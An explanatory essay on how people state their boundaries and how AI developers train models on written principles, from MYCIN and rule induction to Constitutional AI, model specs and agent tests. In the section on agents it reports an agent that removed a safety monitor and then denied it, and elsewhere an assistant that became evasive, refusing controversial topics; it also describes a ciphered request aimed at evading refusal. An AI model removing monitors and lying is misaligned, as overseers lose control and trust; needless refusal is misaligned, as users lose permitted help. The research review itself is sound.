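MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and did well in several formal evaluations. William Clancey then tried to use its rules to teach medical students, and found that the rules omitted much of what a student needs to know. One of his examples is a prohibition: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program did not contain this reason and could only repeat the rule.

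The omission does harm only in unusual cases. Suppose a seven-year-old has a deadly infection that only tetracycline can cure. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule will prescribe it even though it stains teeth, but a program that has only the rule will withhold it. Clancey (1981) notes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification.

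When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Some did answer, but so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between a fact and a conclusion are usually the same for every patient, so an expert doesn't need to think them through each time.

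Some of MYCIN's rules also contained assumptions that nobody had written down. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before considering whether the patient was an alcoholic. Its author had assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the program treated the age as one more condition.

The rule "Never read my private messages" has the same gaps. The owner may want to protect friends who wrote to her in confidence, or she may not want the company that runs the assistant to have copies. The first reason would probably allow the assistant to open a delivery notice, and the second might not. If she gives her reason along with the rule, the assistant can use it when the rule's wording doesn't settle a case, though the physicians' answers suggest she may not have a reason ready.

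### The soybean experiment

*Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared two ways of building a program to diagnose soybean diseases. One version used rules that plant pathologists stated in interviews. The other used rules that a learning program derived from a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. Deriving general rules from examples is called induction.

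The researchers took care to represent what the pathologists said. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes how they separated significant signs of a disease from merely confirmatory ones. The significant signs counted for 80% of a disease's score and the confirmatory ones for 20%. The significant signs of powdery mildew, for example, are abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface, and the time of year (August or September). The confirmatory signs are low rainfall and normal or higher temperatures. A plant that had all the significant signs and one of the two confirmatory ones scored $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Downy mildew scored 0.79 for the same plant. The program named the disease with the highest score as its first choice and listed any others within 0.2 of it as alternatives.

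They tested both sets of rules on 340 diagnosed plants:

| Result | Rules stated by pathologists | Rules induced from examples |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diseases listed per plant, on average | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always put the right disease on a list of about three, but they were much worse at ranking the list. This suggests that the pathologists knew which signs mattered but had more trouble saying how much each one counted. The researchers may be partly at fault, because they assumed the split of 80% and 20%. For boundaries, a good shortlist might be enough, because an assistant that reliably identified the doubtful cases could ask its owner about them.

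Revising the stated rules also helped. Michie describes an earlier version of the test, from 1976, with 376 plants. The rules stated by the pathologist Barry Jacobsen diagnosed 83% of them correctly, while the induced rules diagnosed all but one correctly. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules with the help of a computer and raised their accuracy to 93%, closing more than half of the gap. He still used the program's rules as his own reference from then on.

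Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that the learning program in the soybean experiment already contained knowledge obtained from experts, so the experiment compared stated rules with a mixture of statements and examples. Pathologists' knowledge also shaped the list of features that described each plant. Bloomfield considers such lists perhaps the most crucial input to induction, and asks why experts who can't fully explain their decisions should be any better at choosing suitable features and examples. Bratko and Michie reply that every method needs a good list of features, and that the soybean results show experts can supply suitable examples. In defending induction, they concede that it also relies on what experts say. Michie thought experts had no trouble naming the relevant measurements, although they often added unnecessary ones.

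The data also have problems. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, examined a public copy, and Bloedorn (1992) passed on Edwards's notes in *Soybean data explanation*. Two of the pathologists' rules looked wrong. Their rule for a root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test plants with the disease had grown in above-normal rainfall. For a leaf spot, their rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. The public data agreed with the induced rule, but another file from Michalski's group agreed with the pathologists, so Edwards could not tell which was right.

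Edwards also applied some of the pathologists' rules by hand but could not reproduce the published results, probably because the public copy of the data differed from the original. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain. But the two doubtful rules could account for at most six percentage points of the 26-point gap, because only 20 of the 340 plants had the diseases those rules covered.

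### Students grading lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel wanted a comparison in which the learning programs received no expert knowledge. They asked business students to grade 100 hypothetical lecturers on a five-point scale. Each lecturer had four ratings, also on five-point scales, for teaching of important concepts, teaching method, ability to interest students, and attitude toward them. The students then wrote if-then rules describing how they had graded. They had no time limit, and someone was available to help.

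Most students finished the grading in under 20 minutes, but most of those who completed the rules needed more than an hour. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction. This is evidence that such rules are hard to write, although participation was voluntary and some of the other 25 may just have lost interest. The published results cover only the 14, who may have been unusually patient or good at the task.

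The 14 students graded 95 lecturers each on average and wrote about 13 rules each. For each student, the researchers trained a neural network on 70% of the grades and used it to predict the rest. They did the same with two simpler methods, and they also tested how well the student's own rules predicted those held-out grades. They measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades:

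| Source of the predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.32 |
| Regression (a weighted sum of the ratings) | 0.53 |
| OLM, a method that learns from ordered examples | 0.55 |
| The student's written rules | 1.27 |

The network did better than the written rules for all 14 students. (The published averages appear to divide the total for 14 students by 15. The correct figures would be about 0.34 for the networks and 1.36 for the rules, which does not affect the comparison.) The students' grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so always guessing the average grade would have given an error of about 0.98. On average, the students' descriptions of their own grading predicted it worse than that constant guess would have.

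This result is surprisingly bad, and the scoring may explain part of it. Four ratings with five levels each allow 625 different lecturers, and 13 rules may leave many of them out. Ben-David and Mandel do not explain what they did when no rule applied. They do list other reasons for caution. The students were not experienced decision-makers and may not have put much effort into rules about imaginary lecturers. The task was so simple that it may not have needed expertise, which could have favored the learning programs. The researchers also treated each student's first draft as final, whereas developers of real expert systems revise the rules over a long period. Jacobsen's improvement from 83% to 93% suggests that revision matters.

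The experiment compared the students' rules with the grades they had given. This was a fair test, because the students had set out to describe how they graded. It would be a less fair test of a boundary. If a student writes "a lecturer who is rude to students should never get the top grade" but has given one the top grade, the rule misdescribes the grading, but the student may think the grade was the mistake. Still, the experiment shows that a person who honestly tries to summarize a series of decisions can do it very badly, which is a reason to doubt an owner's summary of what she usually allows.

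### Why people misdescribe their own decisions

Psychologists had studied this problem before the expert systems boom. In a typical experiment, people judge many cases from a few pieces of information, or cues, such as a patient's test scores. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much weight each cue had in the judgments, and compare these weights with the ones people say they used. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such experiments in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971) and found that people overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. An owner might say that the sender, the subject and the date all affect which emails her assistant may open, even though her decisions depend almost entirely on the sender.

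This fits the student experiment. The regression's average error was about 0.35 for 13 of the 14 students, close to the networks' 0.32, but it failed badly for the other student, with an error of 3.4. So a simple weighted sum described most students' grading well, even though their own rules did not.

People also apply their own policies inconsistently. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, then used it to judge the patients instead. On average, the formulas' judgments had a correlation of 0.31 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians' own. A formula removes the inconsistency that tiredness or distraction may add to a clinician's judgments. The improvement was small, but it suggests that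 a model of someone's choices can reflect their aims better than the individual choices do. This supports learning from behavior, provided that the errors are random.

Nisbett and Wilson argued more broadly in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no access to the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices much as an observer would, by working out a plausible reason from general ideas about why people do things, rather than by looking inward.

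Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked and when. People can report their thoughts fairly accurately if they say them aloud during the task or immediately afterwards. They are less accurate when asked about things they never paid attention to, or when asked later for general reasons, because they then have to infer an answer. On this view, the shoppers couldn't report the effect of position because they had never noticed it.

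The knowledge engineers asked people for a general account of many past decisions, as did Ben-David and Mandel. If Ericsson and Simon are right, this is the kind of report people are worst at giving, and they should do better when asked about one decision with the details in front of them. Writing instructions for a language model can be hard for the same reason.

These findings apply only partly to the owner's rule about her messages, because the rule is an instruction rather than a report on her past choices. They apply more directly if the assistant asks her why she approved an earlier request or which messages she considers private.

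### Correcting one case at a time

Ripple-down rules are a way of building an expert system by asking experts only about particular cases. Paul Compton and colleagues developed them in the late 1980s, after years of maintaining a program that added comments to laboratory reports for family doctors. According to Richards, the idea behind them is that experts justify a conclusion rather than explain how they reached it, and the justification depends on the case in front of them. The method therefore has the expert review the program's conclusion about a real case instead of stating a general rule. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert gives the right one and picks out a feature of the case that justifies the change.

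Richards illustrates this with animals. The program starts with no conclusion about anything.

1. It sees an animal that croaks. The expert says that it is a frog, because it croaks. The program stores this rule together with the case that prompted it, which is called the rule's cornerstone case.
2. It sees an animal that growls and has black spots. No rule applies. The expert says that it is a leopard, because of the spots.
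3. It sees an animal that croaks and has black spots and short back legs, and concludes that it is a frog. The expert says that it is a toad. The program compares this animal with the cornerstone frog, and the expert chooses a difference, such as the short back legs. The program adds an exception to the frog rule: if the animal also has short back legs, it is a toad.
4. It sees a black animal with black spots that does not croak, and concludes that it is a leopard. The expert says that it is a panther, because of its color, and the program adds an exception to the leopard rule.

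In its basic form, the method never deletes or edits a rule. Each correction applies only where the old rule gave the wrong answer, and it must not change the conclusion for the cornerstone case. The expert can therefore correct a rule without knowing how the rest of the program works.

The method has had considerable practical success. According to Richards, 14 pathology laboratories used a commercial version to build about 100 sets of rules, which had processed an estimated 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute, even when the set already contained thousands. These figures show that experts can keep supplying small corrections, but without a controlled comparison they don't show that the resulting rules are more accurate than rules from interviews or induction.

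An assistant could use the same procedure for boundaries. It would start with the owner's rule against reading private messages. When she approved a request to look up a door code, it would ask what made this request different, and she might answer that she was standing outside and had asked for the code. The assistant would store that as an exception. The exception would not cover the sister's birthday present, whereas a program that only counted approvals might extend the approval to every later request. If she could not name any difference for the request she approved late in the evening, then either the rule is stricter than she wants or the approval was a mistake, and the assistant could ask her which.

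This method suits laboratory reports better than boundaries, because a pathologist can correct a wrong comment before it reaches the doctor, but an assistant cannot undo reading a message. Richards reports that experts usually needed two or three cases to make a rule precise enough, and for a boundary each of those cases could be a violation. The assistant would have to show the owner what it planned to do and wait for her answer, at least until it had seen enough cases. The method also assumes that the expert examines each conclusion carefully, but people may not do that when they are approving a long run of prompts.

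### Prohibitions that do not come to mind

Correcting cases works only for situations that have come up. An owner who sets up an assistant in advance has to think of her prohibitions herself, and people seem to be worse at listing prohibitions than at saying what one should do. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (2021), Malle, Austerweil and colleagues showed 119 people pictures of everyday places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Participants had a minute per picture to type as many norms as they could. One group listed what you are supposed to do there, another what you are allowed to do, and a third what you are not allowed to do.

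| Measure | Supposed to do | Allowed to do | Not allowed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per place, on average | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average share of people naming each of the ten most common norms | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Share of the most common norms that appeared for only one of the eight places | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |

People listed fewer prohibitions, agreed less about them, and tended to repeat the same ones for different places. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger study that asked what was "forbidden", so the negative wording of "not allowed" does not explain it.

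Malle and colleagues suggest that prohibitions come to mind mainly when someone considers doing the forbidden thing. People arriving at a beach don't think about the rule against murder because they aren't considering murder. A beach where some people might go naked is more likely to need an explicit rule against nudity. This could be a serious problem for AI agents. An owner is unlikely to consider reading ten years of a friend's messages to choose a present, so she may not think of a rule against it when she sets up her assistant.

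Demonstrations rarely reveal such a prohibition either, as with the farmyard detour. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) points out that other people's reactions also help little, because people seldom praise each other for obeying a prohibition and express disapproval only after someone breaks it. The paper therefore recommends giving a robot an initial set of norms and letting it revise them through instruction, observation and requests for advice.

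A designer could also name possible actions and ask about each one, as Yan did in the study of AI assistants. Malle and colleagues tested something similar in a second experiment, showing participants 14 actions with each picture, half from the norms people had listed for that place and half from norms for other places. Participants said whether each action was, for example, forbidden there. They confirmed 83% of the prohibitions from the same place, although many of these had occurred to only a minority of people in the first study. But they also confirmed 68% of the prohibitions from other places, compared with 51% for things one is supposed to do. They also took longer to confirm prohibitions from the same place, about 1.5 seconds compared with 1.1 seconds for things one is supposed to do.

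Malle and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty telling which prohibitions belong to which place. That may be right, but their measure counts every "yes" to a prohibition from another place as a failure to discriminate. Some of those prohibitions may apply in both places, even if nobody listed them for both. The eight places were also ordinary public ones, and they acknowledge that dangerous settings might bring more prohibitions to mind. It remains to be tested whether people can readily list their boundaries for an assistant with access to their email and bank account.

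The yes-or-no answers in this experiment also don't show how strong a prohibition is. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four other studies in which people consistently ranked expressions of disapproval in the same order, with "unacceptable" stronger than "frowned upon" but weaker than "forbidden". An owner can use such words to tell her assistant which of her limits are soft. The assistant would otherwise have to observe many of her choices to infer this.

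## Training AI systems on written principles

An expert system ran its rules as code, so a rule against giving tetracycline to young children took effect whenever a case matched it. A language model is a program trained to produce text, and it has no list of coded rules. A sentence like "Never read private messages" affects its behavior only if developers trained it on that sentence, or trained it to follow instructions and someone gives it the sentence as an instruction. The owner's rule reaches her assistant as an instruction. AI companies also have their own rules, and they have tried several ways of training models on them.

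### Boundaries hidden in human comparisons

Before companies trained models on written principles, they mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A preference model learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well.

Any boundary the model learns this way is implicit in the picks. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, point out that the method typically takes tens of thousands of judgments, and that nobody can summarize what so many add up to. Their company, Anthropic, had run into this problem with an earlier assistant, which became more evasive than the company wanted. The people comparing its answers to harmful requests had rewarded evasive ones, so it often refused to discuss controversial subjects.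 After one objectionable request, it could keep dodging questions for the rest of the conversation.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues replaced the human judgments about harm with short written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage of training, a model corrects its own answers:

1. The researchers give a harmful request to a model trained only to be helpful. Asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
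2. They pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticize its answer accordingly. It replies that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They ask for a rewritten answer, and the model now advises against the idea.
4. They repeat the criticism and rewriting, with a newly drawn principle each time, until they have four revisions.
5. They train a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

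They did this for about 183,000 requests, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request, and another model judges which is better under a randomly chosen principle. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judging model gives a probability for each answer, and a preference model learns from these probabilities. In the usual form of a preference model, the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ of two answers are related to the probability that A is better by

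$$P(A \text{ is better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If the judging model gives A an 80% chance, the preference model should learn a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, between the scores. When Bai and colleagues let the judging model reason in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. A probability of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and such confident labels led to more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the gap to about 0.4 or less, worked better.

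Only the labels for harm came from the principles. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than those trained on human feedback, and it was almost never evasive. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The people whose choices trained the earlier assistant had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the earlier assistant's score.

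It is less clear how much the wording of the principles mattered. Using more principles did not make the revised answers noticeably more harmless. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally better than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism. The model may have relied mainly on a general idea of harm that it had learned from other text. That could be enough for limits most people share, but the model cannot learn the owner's own idea of "private" from that text.

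After too much training, the assistant became harsh or preachy, and told users things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction did seem to help. With human feedback, the researchers would have had to collect new comparisons instead.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses the principles to produce training examples, and then trains the model on the examples alone. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that the model must then work out the rule from its applications, much as the newcomer had to guess from five drivers' routes that a street was closed. OpenAI's method teaches the text itself to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer:

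1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They show it a request together with the relevant safety rules. It writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. The developers delete the rules from the examples but keep the reasoning, and train the model on what is left. It learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
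5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that comply.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked its o1 model for an untraceable way to take payments on a pornographic site. The user wrote the request in a simple cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

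OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. A more cautious model refuses more malicious requests but usually refuses more harmless ones too, so improving on both suggests that o1 distinguished between them more accurately. However, GPT-4o did not reason before answering, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of knowing the rules from the benefit of reasoning.

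### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its 2023 version partly because Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations. Much of the new text gives reasons for its guidance. Its main author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, says in Valentine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026) that it explains to Claude what matters "so that it can use good judgment in difficult cases".

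Training a model on the reasons for its rules remedies the problem Clancey found in MYCIN, whose rules came without reasons. But the model can also use those reasons to justify a bad exception. Anthropic keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the constitution to generate training data and rank answers.

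OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is intended mainly for human readers and describes the behavior the company wants without fixing how to train for it. Every instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails when instructions conflict. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Below these rules are defaults. Hints from the context can override some defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override others.

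The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI organized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy of instructions essentially unchanged. One addition is that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An assistant that followed this would leave the email backup of its owner's messages alone, even though her rule does not mention backups.

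Both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes depart from these texts. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a change in the Spec or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Whose rules they are

Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc for research and thought that a wider group of people should eventually revise them. AI companies still write the main sets of principles. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the result. Users can direct the model within limits the company sets.

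Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public in 2023 to help write a constitution for an AI system. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The voters fell into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had enough support in both. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as principles, so the constitution was partly the researchers' work.

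About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behavior to encourage rather than bad behavior to avoid. This may be because prohibitions come to mind less easily, as Malle and colleagues found. If so, a public vote may be a poor way to collect prohibitions.

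The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including age, religion and disability.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, found that people mostly agreed with the spec, and changed some passages where they disagreed.

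Exercises like these measure an injunctive norm, which is what people in a group think an AI system ought to do. Requiring support from both groups of voters also removes whatever people disagree about. People probably disagree about whether an assistant may read its owner's messages to choose a present, so the owner would still have to decide that herself.

### Vague terms, conflicts and unforeseen cases

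A model that has to apply a vague term must supply part of the rule itself. Many of Bai and colleagues' principles, for example, ask for the less harmful answer without defining harm. OpenAI likewise says that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context, and that a more intelligent model would still need someone to decide how to weigh one value against another.

Clear principles can still conflict. Under the Model Spec, models should be warm and should not lie, but when a user proudly shares a bad poem, a white lie would be the warmest answer. OpenAI settles this case in the text by saying that the model should be polite but not tell the white lie. It cannot do this for every pair of principles, and Mowshowitz notes that the five new values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to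 do in difficult cases. OpenAI itself says that good examples should deal with hard cases near the boundary.

Written principles also can't cover every case. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs courts to apply it to cases its drafters did not foresee. A model in the middle of a task has no court to consult, so it has to decide for itself or ask.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for weak points in written principles in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. If the principles settle a case, models trained on them should respond alike, so disagreement between models may point to a gap or contradiction. The researchers started from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They gave the requests to twelve models from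 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored how strongly each answer favored each value from 0 to 6, and measured how much the scores varied. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

Disagreement between companies is weak evidence of a flaw, because the companies may want different things. The researchers therefore tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Spec. All five broke it on the same request 5 to 13 times as often when the request was one that caused high disagreement. Three other models judged whether the answers complied, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When capable models given the text cannot agree on whether an answer complies, the text is probably unclear.

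OpenAI trained the study's five models at different times, so some of the violations may come from judging older models by newer rules. The researchers also wrote the requests to force a conflict, so the 70,000 cases do not show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The method is more useful for finding passages to rewrite. An owner could try it on a small scale by having several models apply her rule to imaginary cases and reading only the ones where the models disagree.

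### Models that state a rule and break it

A model may endorse a rule and then make choices that go against it, even when the rule is clear. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested this using economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and paired them with concrete situations. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching situations, a nurse or an engineer walked into a room, and the model had to choose "she" or "he" for them.

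The researchers compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general with how often its choices followed that principle. A model that endorsed the principle in nine wordings out of ten but followed it in only half of the situations would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. A model without stereotypes still has to choose "she" or "he" for the nurse. Another general question asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the matching situation asked the model to choose a partner itself, so someone could believe that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer candidate.

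Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how much the result depends on the way researchers ask. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles. To get a stated ranking, they asked 24 models which of two values mattered more. To get a revealed ranking, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

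| Answers allowed in the general questions | Answers allowed in the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two values | One of the two actions | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | One of the two actions | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Also "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

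Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same in the first two rows. The correlation rose because the researchers left out every comparison where the model answered "equal" or "depends". Models gave these neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the general questions. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them so often that too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking. A study that forces a choice may therefore report that a model broke a principle when the model had no settled preference.

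Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. The instruction rarely brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made every tested Claude model less consistent. They cite earlier work by Andy Liu and colleagues, who found that instructions improved agreement by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six.

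However, a model that ranks privacy tenth among 16 values could still obey a ban on reading messages, because a ranking of values is not a boundary. These studies mostly show that general statements of priority poorly predict particular choices, so an owner has reason to tell her assistant what it may not do instead of which values to hold.

### From conversation to action

An agent's rule-breaking can have consequences that a chatbot's answer would not. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A single incident does not show how often agents act differently from what models say in conversation, and there are still few systematic tests.

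In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as travel agents in 13 scenarios. In each, a user asked for an exciting experience in a city without mentioning animals. The model could search a list of six to eight activities, check the details and buy tickets. At least one activity exploited animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, and the researchers wrote its description to match the request best. They varied the prices, ratings and order, and recorded 156 results per model.

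Buying at random would have avoided the harmful activities 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, avoiding them 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst, at 19%. But the test favored the harmful option, and a user who asks for an authentic local spectacle may well want the bullfight. The low scores show that concern for animals did not outweigh a good match to the request. Showing that the models acted against their own principles would also require knowing how each one responds to questions about bullfights in conversation.

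The researchers then made a single change, telling the agent that it worked for a company that prefers experiences that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The instruction did not rule out any activity. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average increase of 48. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while the older GPT-4.1 reached only 54%. The instruction worked far better than the rankings in Mahajan and colleagues' study, perhaps because it named a few concerns that clearly applied to the task, while a model given a ranking of 16 values has to work out which ones matter.

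Without the instruction, the results differed greatly between similar activities. The agents avoided the harmful option in 83% of bookings when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. A model that applied a general rule against exploiting captive sea animals would have treated the two much more similarly. Brazilek and colleagues found that agents tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). This suggests that the models had learned objections to particular activities from their training text. An owner's rule about her own messages hasn't been publicized in this way, so she can't expect an agent to apply it unless she states it.

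## Where people's words and conduct diverge

People also state rules and then act against them. The owner told her assistant never to read her private messages, then let it do so three times. Her rule may be stricter than she wants, or her approvals may have been lapses, and the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which. Knowing what usually distorts each kind of evidence helps. People tend to misstate their boundaries when a question is hypothetical, when they want to look good, or when they don't know their own habits. They tend to act against their boundaries because of temptation, habit, inattention, pressure or the lack of a better option.

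### Why people misstate their boundaries

People can answer a hypothetical question without bearing the consequences. Economists measure how this affects answers by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when researchers collect the money. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method for both amounts. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so someone who would pay $20 would typically claim $27. An owner choosing her assistant's settings also answers before she faces the consequences. She may say it should never read her messages, then want it to when she is locked out and the door code is in one of them.

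Moral judgments also change when the choice is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked 208 people about versions of the trolley dilemma, in which they could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants then had to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking a single mouse instead. Some only imagined this choice, while others had real mice in front of them and did not know that the shock was fake. Those who imagined it were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse. The answers about trolleys did not predict what people did to real mice, though they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

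Bialek (2019) disputes the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. The trolley answers are a weak test because the questions concerned killing people, while the real choice concerned hurting mice. Someone could consistently refuse to kill a person but agree to hurt a mouse. Comparing choices about imagined and real mice avoids this problem, and suggests that people overstate how firmly they would refuse to cause harm themselves. It does not show that the imagined answers were mistaken. A participant who pressed the button may have discovered that the five mice mattered more to her than she had expected, or she may have done something she would still call wrong.

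People also misreport what they do or want in order to look good. After elections, for example, the share of people who tell pollsters they voted is usually higher than the official turnout. An owner might tell a researcher that she would never let software read her friends' messages because she wants to sound considerate. She has less reason to keep up appearances when she chooses her own settings, since nobody is watching and her choice takes effect. Even people who answer honestly in private can misjudge themselves, like the students whose written rules predicted their own grading so badly.

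### Why people act against their boundaries

People do much of what they do without deciding to. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enroll new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees could join or leave the plan both before and after the change. Participation was 49% when they had to sign up and 86% when they had to opt out. An observer who treated participation as a preference would have concluded that the automatically enrolled employees cared much more about saving. Similarly, an owner who leaves her assistant's access to her messages switched on may never have opened the settings page.

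Pressure can make people do things they plainly object to. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they believed were electric shocks to another person, up to the highest level on the machine, because an experimenter told them to go on. Many sweated, trembled or protested as they did it. Their compliance would have been a very poor guide to their boundaries. An approval prompt puts far less pressure on the assistant's owner, but it interrupts her work, and after many prompts she may approve the next one just to get back to work.

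These causes all make people look more permissive in their behavior than they are, while hypothetical questions and the wish to look good often make them sound stricter. Either kind of distortion can explain why someone says "never" and then approves, so researchers have to look at what led to both the statement and the approval.

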